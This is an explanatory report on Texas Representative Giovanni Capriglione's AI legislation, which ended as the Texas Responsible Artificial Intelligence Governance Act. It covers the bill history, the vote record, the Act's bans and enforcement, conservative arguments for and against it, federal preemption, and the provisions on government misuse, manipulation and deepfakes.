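# Giovanni Capriglione's Case for Regulating AI in Texas

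## Capriglione, the two Texas bills and the record of public statements

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House of Representatives, wrote the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law came out of two bills. The first, HB 1709, would have put duties on companies that make or use AI systems for important decisions about people. The second, HB 149, dropped most of those duties, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025. When the first draft appeared, Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025* described it as a possible blueprint for other Republican-led states, which is much of the reason Capriglione's arguments have drawn attention outside Texas.

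Capriglione has a bachelor's degree in physics from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and an MBA from Santa Clara University. He worked for computer engineering companies and then in private equity, and has represented the 98th district, in suburban Tarrant County, since January 2013. In 2023 he was the primary author of the state's consumer privacy law, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which he discussed on a law firm's podcast, Data Privacy Unlocked's *Legislating Data Privacy Series*. Another of his bills that year, HB 2060, created an advisory council to study how state agencies use AI, and he joined it. In 2024 he chaired both the House select committee on AI and the Innovation and Technology Caucus, a bipartisan group of Texas legislators. He also sat on the steering committee of a multistate AI working group launched by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut.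 A version of Maroney's own AI bill became law in Colorado. Armin Mizani, elected in 2026, will soon succeed Capriglione in the House.

### From a request for information to a signed law

The Texas legislature takes up bills only from January to June of odd-numbered years (Fortune, 2025), so Capriglione did his preparation in 2024. He first issued a request for information, which was open from 22 January to 15 March and drew 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, non-profits and academics. He summarized them at a meeting on 14 May in his slides, *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (Capriglione, 2024). By his account, respondents agreed that rules should cover only high-risk uses, that a single agency should enforce them, and that private parties should have no right to sue. They disagreed about which uses are high-risk and who should bear the cost of compliance.

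According to the slides, a first draft was due that summer, a second in the fall and a filed bill in November. The work took longer, and the 41-page public draft came out in the fall. By then, Capriglione said more than 300 experts and others had been consulted. He filed HB 1709 just before Christmas and HB 149 less than three months later. The dates from March 2025 onwards come from the bill history in *TX HB149* (2025), a page on the legislative tracking service LegiScan.

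| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 January 2024 | Capriglione issues the request for information |
| 14 May 2024 | Stakeholder meeting |
| Autumn 2024 | Public draft |
| 23 December 2024 | Capriglione files HB 1709 |
| 14 March 2025 | Capriglione files HB 149 |
| 26 March and 2 April 2025 | House committee hearings |
| 22 April 2025 | House, second reading: 137 to 10 |
| 23 April 2025 | House, third reading: 146 to 3 |
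| 1 and 20 May 2025 | Senate committee hearings |
| 23 May 2025 | Senate passes an amended text: 31 to 0 |
| 30 May 2025 | House accepts the Senate's amendments: 121 to 17 |
| 22 June 2025 | Governor Abbott signs |
| 1 January 2026 | The Act takes effect |

Accounts of the April vote differ because the House voted twice. The news channel NY1 (2025) reported ten members against the bill in the first vote and said that one more House vote, a formality, was still to come. *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), from the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, gives the second result, 146 to 3. The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) records the second-reading vote of 22 April as 137 to 10 and names the ten, among them Brian Harrison, the Republican critic whom NY1 interviewed. The chief clerk's certificate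 on the final text gives 146 to 3 for the following day.

When the bill came back from the Senate on 30 May for its last House vote, 17 members voted no and another ten were absent. The roll call doesn't record their reasons, so it is unclear whether the Senate's changes put these members off or they had come to doubt the bill for some other reason. The bill still had broad support, with eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors listed on LegiScan.

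Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) with a reservation. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and states that ignored it would lose federal funds. In a message filed with the signed copy, Abbott wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He directed state agencies to do whatever was necessary to keep their federal money if the moratorium passed.

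### The Act and its vocabulary

The final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, mainly prohibits a short list of uses. Nobody may build or deploy an AI system with the aim of inciting people to suicide, violence or crime, infringing constitutional rights, or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Nor may anyone develop or distribute a system meant to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Two further prohibitions apply only to government bodies. They may not use AI for social scoring, and they may not use biometric data or images gathered from the internet to identify people without their consent if doing so would infringe those people's rights. Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers must tell patients when a service involves one. The Act also sets up a testing programme for companies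 and a seven-member advisory council, which can report and recommend but cannot make binding rules.

Only the attorney general can sue a violator. A licensing agency can add its own sanctions, but only after a finding of violation and on the attorney general's recommendation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. A state agency need not carry out a duty under the Act in any fiscal year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated the money, an exception that appears near the end of the Act and that summaries tend to leave out.

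Much of the argument over the two bills depends on a few legal terms. If a landlord buys software that rates applicants for a flat, the firm that wrote the software is the developer and the landlord is the deployer. Choosing who gets the flat is a consequential decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's access to something important. Capriglione's list of such decisions, which he took from the 2023 privacy law, also covers lending, insurance, health care, education, employment, criminal justice and basic necessities such as food and water. The first bill classed software that makes or substantially shapes a consequential decision as a high-risk AI system. It would have required both the firm and the landlord to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or effect resulting from the use of an automated system.

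Now suppose that the software turns down disabled applicants more often than others, although nobody meant it to. Lawyers call this a disparate impact. It would not be enough to establish a violation of the Act, because most of the prohibitions that apply to private companies have an intent requirement, meaning that they cover only systems built or used for a forbidden purpose. Under the discrimination provision, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. Without other evidence, the landlord would probably not be liable under TRAIGA, though housing law might still apply.

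Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in a way that affects how others treat them. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* cites Human Rights Watch's example of a system that rates people who claim public benefits as fraud risks. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that passes for a real person or event. The testing programme is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company may try out an AI system for up to 36 months with relief from licensing and some other state rules, but not from the Act's prohibitions. The cure period is the time a company has to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, 60 days in the Act and 30 in the autumn draft. Preemption means that a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. The Act preempts any city or county rule on AI, and the moratorium that worried Abbott would have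 done something similar to the Act.

### The public record and its limits

There is plenty of material on what the Act provides but less on what Capriglione thinks. The most useful early document is the set of slides from May 2024, in which he listed what he saw as the benefits and threats of AI and his reasons for state action. The headings are his own and predate the first bill and the campaign against it, but they don't give his reasoning. For example, "the loss of truth" appears in a list of threats without explanation. Every slide is marked "for discussion purposes only", and Capriglione told the meeting that the framework would change as technology, other laws and feedback did. It changed a good deal, since the slides left out government bodies altogether and the Act gave them many of its duties.

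The next statements are those his office released to promote the bills. They include an email to stakeholders that went out with the autumn draft, a press release on the filing of HB 1709, which Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence* quoted, and a social media post after the House's final vote. The email described the legislation as "a uniquely Texan framework" and the post described it as "the nation's most robust, outcomes-based AI regulatory framework". Both descriptions are promotional and hard to test. The statements are good evidence of how Capriglione wanted people to see the legislation, but poor evidence of which considerations mattered most to him.

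The longest set of direct quotations comes from a June 2025 interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Capriglione compared the Act with Colorado's law, explained the penalties and criticised the federal moratorium. The interview took place after the Act was signed, so it gives the reasons for the narrower bill in hindsight. It also mixes quotation with the reporter's paraphrase, and the remarks on the intent requirement come from Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, not from Capriglione.

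In the interview, as the reporter paraphrased it, Capriglione imagined an insurance company whose AI tool wrongly denied cover to 5,000 homeowners, and suggested that the company could be liable for each denial. The Act's text does not seem to support this. The prohibition on discrimination does not apply to insurers already subject to insurance law on unfair discrimination, and a tool that merely makes mistakes does not have the purpose the Act forbids. The reporter's paraphrase may have left something out, or Capriglione may have had a broader law in mind than the one he passed. The enrolled text is the better authority on what the Act does, though the interview is useful for understanding his aims.

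Capriglione told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that he was "more than cautiously optimistic" about AI, and he described the bill to NY1 as "a delicate balancing act". The articles around such quotations are less reliable than the quotations themselves. NY1 reported that HB 149 requires websites to disclose their use of AI, but the requirement applies to government agencies and health care providers. Both NY1 and the Transparency Coalition described protections for political expression or viewpoints that the signed Act does not contain in those terms. The confusion may come from Capriglione's floor amendment of 22 April, which replaced more than a page of the bill with a single sentence about constitutional rights.

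The record contains few statements by Capriglione from the period when the first bill was under heaviest attack. Fortune asked him for an interview in January 2025 and got no response. The usual explanation for the change from HB 1709 to HB 149 is that he rewrote the bill under criticism from business and free-market groups. That account comes from Pluribus News, not from a quotation of his. It is plausible, and it fits his later remark to the IAPP about "listening to industry", but that mild remark doesn't show how much he gave up willingly.

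Capriglione has probably explained himself more fully in speech than in print. He was a guest on Austin Next, a podcast about the city's technology economy, with the Democratic representative John Bucy III. He also appeared on a podcast for parents, in an episode titled *Guest*, and in a WFAA television interview, *Extended interview with Texas Rep. Giovanni Capriglione on Texas AI Advisory Council*. The podcast pages offer notes and summaries instead of transcripts, so they don't show which words were his. The latest of these appearances, a festival panel in November 2025, is available only in paraphrase. The House Journal prints speeches only when a member moves to have them printed, and its record of HB 149 on 22 April contains the amendment and the roll calls but no debate. The committee hearings, two in each chamber, are therefore the most likely place for a full first-hand defence of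 the bill, but the published history gives only their dates and outcomes.

Some of the words associated with Capriglione are other people's. Staff presumably helped write the slides, which list Spencer Schumacher, the technology caucus's executive director, as a second contact. The Senate committee print of Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) names Charles Schwertner as Senate sponsor and credits the substitute text to Campbell. The committee approved that text by 11 votes to 0. Schwertner then offered three amendments on the Senate floor, all of which passed, so not every phrase in the Act is Capriglione's. The bill analysis that the Texas Legislature published for the Senate includes a passage labelled as the original "Author's/Sponsor's Statement of Intent", which does not make clear whose intent it describes.

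Statements by Capriglione's allies can also be mistaken for his own. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, had him on its podcast to talk about responsible AI. When HB 149 passed the House, the foundation put out a statement praising the bill as both "pro-innovation and pro-humanity". Capriglione may well agree with that phrase, but it came from the foundation.

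## Why a conservative state should regulate AI

Texas Republicans usually agree that the state should stay out of the way of business, so Capriglione had to explain why AI was different. His fullest explanation is nine short lines in the May 2024 slides, under the headings "Why do we need a regulatory framework for AI?" and "Why must Texas act?". With the missing steps filled in, his argument is roughly that AI threatens privacy and individual rights, and companies invest more readily where the rules are clear, so some government ought to write rules. Waiting causes harm, he argues, as Texas learned with privacy. The federal government will not act, and if Texas doesn't either, cities and single-issue bills will create a patchwork of requirements. He concludes that Texas should pass one broad law, which other states may then copy.

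### The premises

"Regulatory certainty brings investment & order" is the most recognisably conservative of the nine lines because it presents regulation as a service to business. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation made the same case for HB 149, saying in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) that the bill gave industry "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape".

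It is less clear how much certainty the Act provides. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) pointed out that a single unsworn complaint is enough for the attorney general to demand documents from a company, although the cure period and several defences make a penalty unlikely. A company can therefore be fairly sure it won't be fined but still not know whether it will be investigated. There is also little evidence about the Act's effect on investment. In *AI Guardrails Can Be Pro-Innovation*, Corte (2026), a former Texas House member, cited the state's 400 data centres and $3.5 billion in state and local tax revenue from AI to argue that guardrails and growth are compatible. But the revenue figure is for 2023, before the Act existed.

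Any legislator could believe that privacy and individual rights need protection, but there is a conservative version of this belief. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas attempts to regulate AI* (2025), a podcast episode about HB 1709, host Matthew Watkins asked why so many Republicans were leaning towards consumer protection this time. Sherri Greenberg, a University of Texas professor and former state representative, answered that legislators had seen what social media did with people's data and didn't want that to happen again. Watkins suggested freedom as another reason, meaning unease about companies or the government intruding on people's private lives.

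Greenberg's answer is close to Capriglione's line that "we waited 30 years" for a privacy law and regretted it. He told the IAPP that many states were pushing for AI laws partly because they recognized they had been late on privacy. The lesson is especially relevant in Texas because the legislature meets so rarely. But Capriglione didn't say what harm the delay on privacy had done, and a cautious conservative could draw the opposite lesson from it. By 2023 Texas could study other states' privacy laws before writing its own, and Pluribus News noted that Republican-led states had ended up with lighter ones. The analogy supports acting early only if the harm done in the meantime is hard to undo. That is plausible for personal data that companies have already collected, but less obviously true for something like hiring software, which an employer can replace.

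The slides also include the line "We must meet the threat our adversaries are posing", which is conservative in tone but hard to connect with a state consumer law. The closest they come to applying it is a later proposal that makers of generative AI models disclose whether their training data came from adversarial nations. Opponents of both bills had the same worry about China but concluded that Texas should regulate less.

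The claim that the federal government "cannot and will not act" appeals to a conservative distrust of Washington, but Democrats make it too. In Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws*, Carol Alvarado, who leads the Democrats in the Texas Senate, said that she had little confidence in Washington's ability to pass protections for Texans. Angela Paxton, a Republican senator, said that "it's hard for Congress to do stuff". The prediction has held up fairly well for protective legislation, but it left out the possibility that federal politicians would act to stop the states.

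### The red state model

In the autumn of 2024, Capriglione said his goal was "a red state model, that other states can go and look at". MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) reported the remark and contrasted his plan with more regulation-heavy bills from James Maroney and other Democrats. According to Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, the press release for HB 1709 went further, describing a blueprint for "other states and nations".

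Two slides headed "Texas Leads" list the features meant to distinguish the Texas model, most of which concern enforcement. Individuals could not sue, whereas an Illinois law on biometric data lets them do so and, until a 2024 reform, could make a company liable for damages for every scan. There would be a single enforcer, either the attorney general or a new AI commission. The Act gave the role to the attorney general, which avoided creating the sort of AI regulator that the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale was urging conservatives to block.

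A company would also have time to fix a violation. Under the Act, it must send the attorney general a written statement with documents showing the fix, and change its internal policies if necessary. "As long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties," Capriglione told the IAPP. The sandbox resembles one that Utah already ran. Applicants must assess their system's effects on consumers and report every quarter. Ferraro and Saber called the sandbox "only a shallow safe harbor", since the Act's prohibitions still apply. Finally, the Act preempts local rules.

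These five features don't determine what companies owe the public. A Democrat could attach them all to a law like Colorado's, and HB 1709 came close to doing so, since it borrowed its main duties from Colorado. HB 1709 was therefore "red" mostly in its enforcement. HB 149 also made the duties lighter.

Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, objected to the ban on private lawsuits. He told The Texas Tribune that such laws often amount to "a lot of nice words and sentiments" unless citizens can sue. Dunmoyer replied that Texans could complain online to the attorney general, whom he called "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town". That remedy depends on the attorney general's willingness to act and on the complaint system, which the Act allowed his office to open as late as 1 September 2026, eight months after the law took effect. The attorney general can use the Act's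 power to demand documents only for complaints made through that system.

It is hard to find a Republican-led state that has followed Texas, though several observers expected other states to do so. Such states do pass AI laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills signed into law that year, 136 of them in states that Trump had won in 2024. But it added that most AI bills are insubstantial or apply only to particular sectors, so the count doesn't show that anyone copied the Act. In Virginia the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill much like HB 1709 ten days after Capriglione introduced HB 149, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The veto rejected the approach of HB 1709, but it came too early to count as adopting that of HB 149.

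In 2026 some Republican legislators in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee backed AI bills that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, critics attacked for imposing rigid safety plans. These bills are closer to a proposal in Capriglione's slides than to the Act itself, which left that proposal out. It would have had the makers of the most capable models report each year on their safety measures. The Utah bill died after the White House intervened. According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), 50 Republican state lawmakers then wrote to Trump that state-led efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles". Some Republicans in other states therefore agree with Capriglione that a conservative may regulate AI, though few have copied his law.

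### Objections from the right

Brian Harrison, a Republican, told NY1 that HB 149 would enlarge the government and that its "hyper regulatory approach" would put Texas at a disadvantage against China. The projected spending and hiring give some support to his complaint about size. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* cites the Legislative Budget Board's estimate that the bill would cost $24.9 million for 2026 and 2027 and $10.2 million a year afterwards, and would add 20 state employees. The estimate includes $4 million a year for outside AI experts to help the attorney general and $3 million a year for the sandbox and its audits. Capriglione made the objection harder to answer by calling HB 149 "probably one of the biggest AI frameworks that any state will pass", as quoted by Texas Scorecard.

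The Act can be defended on limited-government grounds, because many of its duties fall on the state's own agencies and restrict what they may do to citizens. The $3 million for the sandbox also pays for relief from regulation. But Harrison is right that the law costs money and adds staff, and its supporters have to argue that the protection is worth the expense and the added staff.

His point about China is weaker against HB 149 than it would have been against HB 1709. Developers who don't intend any of the harms the Act forbids can keep building models much as before, so it seems unlikely to slow American AI by much. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, gave a more general answer to the Republican congressman Jodey Arrington at a festival in September 2026. Hyams said that China regulates AI use tightly and builds much of its technology on American models, so slowing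 American development would slow China too (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). That last claim is debatable, but the case for the Act doesn't depend on it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute granted that HB 149 had improved on the first bill, but he told Pluribus News that it was still "excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech" and that the matter was better left to the federal government. His objection about commerce has merit, because the Act covers any company whose product Texans use, wherever the company is. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier similarly warned a congressional subcommittee in 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development.

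The House had already removed the part of the bill most open to a free-speech challenge. The committee's version, described in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, would have forbidden platforms to use AI to censor people's political speech by blocking or demonetizing them. The final text also rules out any reading that would impose a requirement harmful to free speech. Thierer made his criticism after these changes, however, and predicted a court challenge. That prediction is plausible because the provisions on incitement and on sexual chatbots that imitate children still concern what AI systems write.

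George P. Bush, a former Texas land commissioner, argued for a single national rule in *To beat China on AI, we must block mishmash of state rules* (2025), an opinion piece for the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. He said he believed in states' rights but made an exception for AI, which he thought too big and fast-moving for fifty different laws. He distinguished "government control" from "government coordination" and asked Washington for coordination.

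### Cities, states and the patchwork

Bush's argument extends Capriglione's concern about a patchwork of rules from local rules to state laws. Capriglione warned that without a comprehensive bill "smaller bills and local legislation" would fill the void, so he sought to preempt local rules. Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* applies the same reasoning to the states. It argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every set of rules and small ones can't, so Congress should replace all the state laws, including the Texas Act.

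The argument about the cost of compliance also applies to states, probably more strongly, because a company that sells software nationally is more likely to struggle with large states' laws than with city ordinances. A defender of the Act also cannot rely on the idea that lower levels of government know their people best, because that would favour cities over Texas.

The two cases differ in whether the higher government replaces the rules it removes with one of its own. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, distinguishes ordinary preemption, which replaces state law with federal law, from a moratorium, which suspends state power without requiring any federal standard. By that test, Congress could fairly replace the Act with a national law that protected people at least as well, but a moratorium without such a law would fail.

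The Act only partly passes the test because it bars local rules but puts few duties on private companies in their place. If a Texas city required landlords to check tenant-screening software for biased results, the ordinance would have no force, and the Act would not require the check itself. In this case, the Act would limit the city much as a moratorium would have limited Texas. HB 1709 would have left a smaller gap because it included duties on high-risk systems.

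The other half of Capriglione's warning, about smaller AI bills, came true even though the Act passed. In the same session, legislators sent the governor about a dozen other AI bills, including two of Capriglione's own, on subjects from sexual deepfakes to health insurance reviews. Most deal with a particular harm and don't obviously conflict with the Act, so smaller bills may be less of a problem than the slides suggested.

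Capriglione evidently saw that differences between state laws were a problem too. A speaker at a discussion published by Dallas Innovates described Capriglione's multistate working group as an effort to avoid a patchwork of laws, and thought that a federal law would solve only some of the problem. Voluntary coordination has had little success. Texas began with a bill close to Colorado's but ended with a different kind of law, which added to the differences between states.

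### The moratorium and the executive order

The ten-year moratorium passed the US House in 2025 as part of a budget bill. A Senate committee then replaced the ban with a condition on broadband money, and the Senate later removed the provision. Capriglione opposed the moratorium. In the IAPP interview, before the provision was removed, he called the proposals too vague and, in the reporter's paraphrase, too "proscriptive". He said, for example, that unclear wording might stop municipalities from approving new data centres. He expected "thousands of court cases" whatever the final language.

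He also doubted that Congress could do the job, since it had not managed to pass "super complicated, technical things like this for a long time". He said it was still far from having anything that would sufficiently protect his constituents. This objection is narrower than a claim that states should always decide, because it leaves room for a good federal law. It also fits the slides, where the case for Texas rests on Washington's failure to act.

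The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *state AI policy preemption* (2025) recommended a narrower moratorium that would restrain states like California but spare those "attempting to align" with the Trump administration's AI policy. This would have saved the Texas bill, but it would make a state's freedom to legislate depend on whether the White House approves of the result. Capriglione's complaints about vagueness and missing protections don't tie that freedom to White House approval.

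On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, again citing a patchwork of rules and competition with China, as the Associated Press' *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025) reported. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, directed the commerce secretary to review them, and threatened the broadband funding of states with "onerous" AI laws. It made an exception for child safety. Texas had $3.3 billion in broadband money at stake, according to FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

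The best-known Texan opponent of federal preemption was Angela Paxton, who had organised a letter from 16 state senators of both parties in November. Thirty-six attorneys general also wrote against it, but Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas and the Act's only enforcer, did not sign.

Capriglione does not appear to have said publicly whether he supported the order. In 2026 he commented on the review of state laws in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, saying that he was not particularly concerned about the White House targeting the Act, which he considered "well within the intent of the White House's framework". He was defending his own law, and the comment does not show what he thinks of the administration's power to challenge other states' laws.

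Capriglione also does not seem to have commented on the main proposal in Congress, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the draft would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but let states regulate how people use AI. The bar would last three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Much of the Texas Act would probably survive because it mostly regulates uses, though several of its prohibitions also cover developing a system with a forbidden purpose. The question was still open in December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported competing views from a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate.

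## Government misuse, manipulation and deepfakes

In the May 2024 slides, Capriglione named six threats from AI: bias, economic disruption, privacy breaches, national security dangers, the erosion of human autonomy and "the loss of truth". Under the heading "Some things should never be allowed", he listed seven uses he considered unacceptable for any AI system. He marked them "already defined", probably because the European Union's AI Act bans similar practices. The Texas Tribune described HB 1709 as modelled on that law.

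Capriglione, in *H.B. No. 1709*, turned six of the seven uses into bans. The Act keeps four, mostly in narrower form.

| Use listed in the slides | HB 1709 | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation to circumvent free will | General ban where significant harm is likely | Ban on intentional incitement to self-harm, violence or crime |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | General ban where harm is likely | No ban |
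| Social scoring | General ban | Ban for government only |
| Untargeted facial recognition | General ban on identifying individuals this way | Ban for government only, where it infringes a right |
| Emotion recognition at work or in education | No ban | No ban |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban on inferring sensitive attributes, such as political opinions | No ban |
| Child sexual abuse material | Ban on systems capable of producing it | Ban on systems meant solely to produce it |

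The Act does the most about privacy. Besides its biometric rules, it requires companies that process personal data for others to help keep the data secure when an AI system handles it. Bias was the main concern of HB 1709, but only a ban on intentional discrimination remains in the Act. The Act does not directly address economic disruption or national security.

### Government use of AI

The May 2024 framework left out government because rules for the state were to come from the AI Advisory Council, which reported to lawmakers that December and then disbanded. According to The Texas Tribune, Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker met with experts and each produced a bill, with Parker's covering government agencies and Capriglione's covering the private sector. HB 149 blurred this division by applying its bans on social scoring and facial recognition only to government. According to the Texas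 Legislature's copy, the bill as filed expressly exempted systems with commercial purposes.

When the IAPP asked about the result, Capriglione said that restricting government "is actually easier to get done because it's a public process". He gave this practical reason in the interview and didn't argue on principle that the state is more dangerous than a company with the same software, since a Texan can change insurers but can't change the agency that decides on food benefits. HB 1709 would also have forbidden social scoring by companies. Restricting government was easier politically, too. Even NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies that opposed HB 149, called the bill's limits on governmental abuse of AI "unobjectionable".

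Capriglione added that agencies would have to write acceptable use policies for their employees, but the Act doesn't require this. He may have been thinking of SB 1964, a separate bill on government use of AI that MultiState lists among those passed in 2025. The Act does require agencies to include AI in their reviews of information technology. The state must also now consider an agency's use of AI when it periodically reviews whether the agency should continue to exist.

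The ban on social scoring applies when a public body's rating may lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or the infringement of a legal right. The bill as Capriglione filed it required all three, which would have made violations very hard to prove. The Texas Legislature's committee version strengthened the protection by changing "all" to "or".

A city that moved people down a housing waiting list because of their social media posts would probably violate the ban. Human Rights Watch's example of rating benefit claimants as fraud risks is less clear, because the agency may be using the rating in the same setting as the behaviour the rating measures. If so, the attorney general would have to show that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate, or that it infringed a right.

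Universities and hospital districts are exempt. The exemption does not appear in the Texas Senate committee's text, so the Senate must have added it on the floor. A public university could therefore score its students without violating this part of the Act, although other laws might prohibit this.

The limit on biometric identification has larger gaps. It applies only "if the gathering would infringe on any right" of the person identified, so the attorney general would first have to show that the gathering was unlawful on some other ground. The definition of "biometric data" in the Texas Legislature's final text also excludes photographs, video and any data generated from them, which facial recognition software generally uses. The ban would probably not apply if the police matched faces from their own street cameras against driving licence photographs. It is more useful against a database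 of photographs scraped from the internet, because it separately mentions gathering images online.

Companies remain subject to an older Texas law on biometric identifiers, which the Act both tightens and loosens. The presence of a person's photograph online no longer counts as consent to capture their biometric identifiers for commercial use. The Senate committee added an exception for images that people make public themselves, so people may have less protection for a selfie on an open profile than for a photograph posted by a friend. The Act also exempts the training of AI models from the older law, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. Capriglione had proposed a similar change in the slides under "Fostering Innovation".

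The third safeguard against government misuse is disclosure. An agency must give notice in plain language even when its use of AI is obvious, though it may do so through a link to another web page. The duty covers only systems "intended to interact with consumers", so an agency must disclose a chatbot that answers questions about benefits but not software that ranks the applications internally. HB 1709 would have required companies with high-risk systems to explain each system's purpose and the factors in its decisions, and would have let people appeal. HB 149 as filed kept a right to appeal, but the committee removed it.

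The Act's exception for duties without specific funding applies to duties to take action, so a state agency without that funding could probably delay disclosure. The exception would not excuse social scoring, because an agency needs no money to refrain from it.

### From free will to incitement

Capriglione put the erosion of human autonomy first among his threats, and "Manipulation of Human Behavior to Circumvent Free Will" first among the uses he would forbid. HB 1709 included a similar ban on AI systems that used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban also required that the system lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way likely to cause significant harm. It covered systems with that "objective or the effect", so a company could have violated it without intending to. Another clause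 would have protected people from systems that exploited them because of characteristics such as age, disability or economic situation.

HB 149 as filed replaced these clauses with two others. One forbade systems that intentionally incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The other barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, which Texas consumer law already covered. The committee dropped the second, and the first became the Act's entire provision on manipulation.

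HB 1709 would have protected a person's ability to decide, whereas the Act forbids inciting certain harmful outcomes. Suppose a companion chatbot learns when its users are loneliest and uses those moments to sell them loans they can't afford. HB 1709 might well have covered this, but the Act does not, because taking out a bad loan is neither self-harm nor a crime. The Act also wouldn't normally cover a chatbot whose poor design leads it to encourage a suicidal user, since the developer didn't intend that result.

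The narrower wording is defensible. Much advertising tries to get people to buy things they would not otherwise have bought, and under the broader wording a court would have had to decide when persuasion "appreciably" impaired a decision. Incitement to suicide or violence is easier to recognise. But the Act could have avoided this difficulty without dropping deception altogether, and the resulting wording has little to do with free will.

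NetChoice complained that even HB 149's reference to intent was unclear, and that developers might be liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. The committee's version addressed the liability concern by exempting defendants when someone else uses the system in a forbidden way. This protection is sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, but it also gives developers less reason to make misuse difficult.

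### Cloned voices and deepfakes

On 29 April 2024, the House select committee on AI, chaired by Capriglione, opened its first hearing with introductory remarks in synthetic speech. The voices came from voice-cloning models trained on public recordings of each member, according to the Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024). Staff then used AI, alongside human editors, to transcribe the five-and-a-half-hour hearing, summarise the testimony and pick out quotations for the report.

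The hearing is the best clue to what Capriglione meant by "the loss of truth" in his slides two weeks later. Matthew Lease, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, warned that fake images of celebrities or explosions could disturb the public peace and move stock markets. Three witnesses spoke about elections. The Texas Tribune later reported that a major concern in the early hearings was whether cloned voices and deepfakes would undermine democracy and public trust. The committee stressed that including a view in its report did not mean endorsing it, so the witnesses' views were not necessarily Capriglione's own.

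His slides at the time called for disclosure of AI-generated content in campaigns and for a requirement that social media companies remove deepfakes they knew to be illegal, including election deepfakes. The Act contains neither proposal. Its deepfake provisions cover only sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and they apply to people who develop or distribute the tools. People who use a general image generator to make such material are instead subject to criminal law.

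HB 1709 would have banned any system "capable of producing" the illegal material. Taken literally, that wording could have covered almost any powerful image generator. The Act's ban applies only if the developer's "sole intent" is to produce or distribute such material, which is too narrow. The maker of an app that undresses people in photographs could add a tool for changing the background and argue that the app had a second purpose.

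The Act is nevertheless broader than HB 1709 in one important respect: it has no exemption for small businesses. HB 1709's exemption covered even the ban on deepfake tools, so a two-person company could have sold an undressing app without violating the bill.

On the House floor, Capriglione also strengthened the Act's protection of children. TCAI reported that he offered two amendments, one on sexual content, and the tracking service BillTrack50 lists both under his name. The text the House passed, unlike the committee's, bans intentionally developing or distributing a system capable of sexual text conversations in which it imitates a child. The Senate narrowed the ban to systems that engage in such conversations. Other bills that year dealt with people who make or spread sexual deepfakes, and one required platforms to remove them on request.

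Several other bills addressed election deepfakes. In *Don't let Texas criminalize free political speech* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, criticized five of them, but not HB 149. FIRE objected that SB 893 would make it a crime to share AI-generated images meant to deceive voters but did not define what counted as deceptive. It also objected that HB 366 would require a disclaimer on altered media in political advertising even when it misled nobody. The rule would apply to anyone who spent $100, with no exception for satire.

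None of the five bills is on MultiState's list of AI bills that the legislature sent to the governor, so the hearing's concern about elections had little effect on the AI laws of 2025. The Act would not stop someone from cloning a candidate's voice to mislead voters, though election law might.

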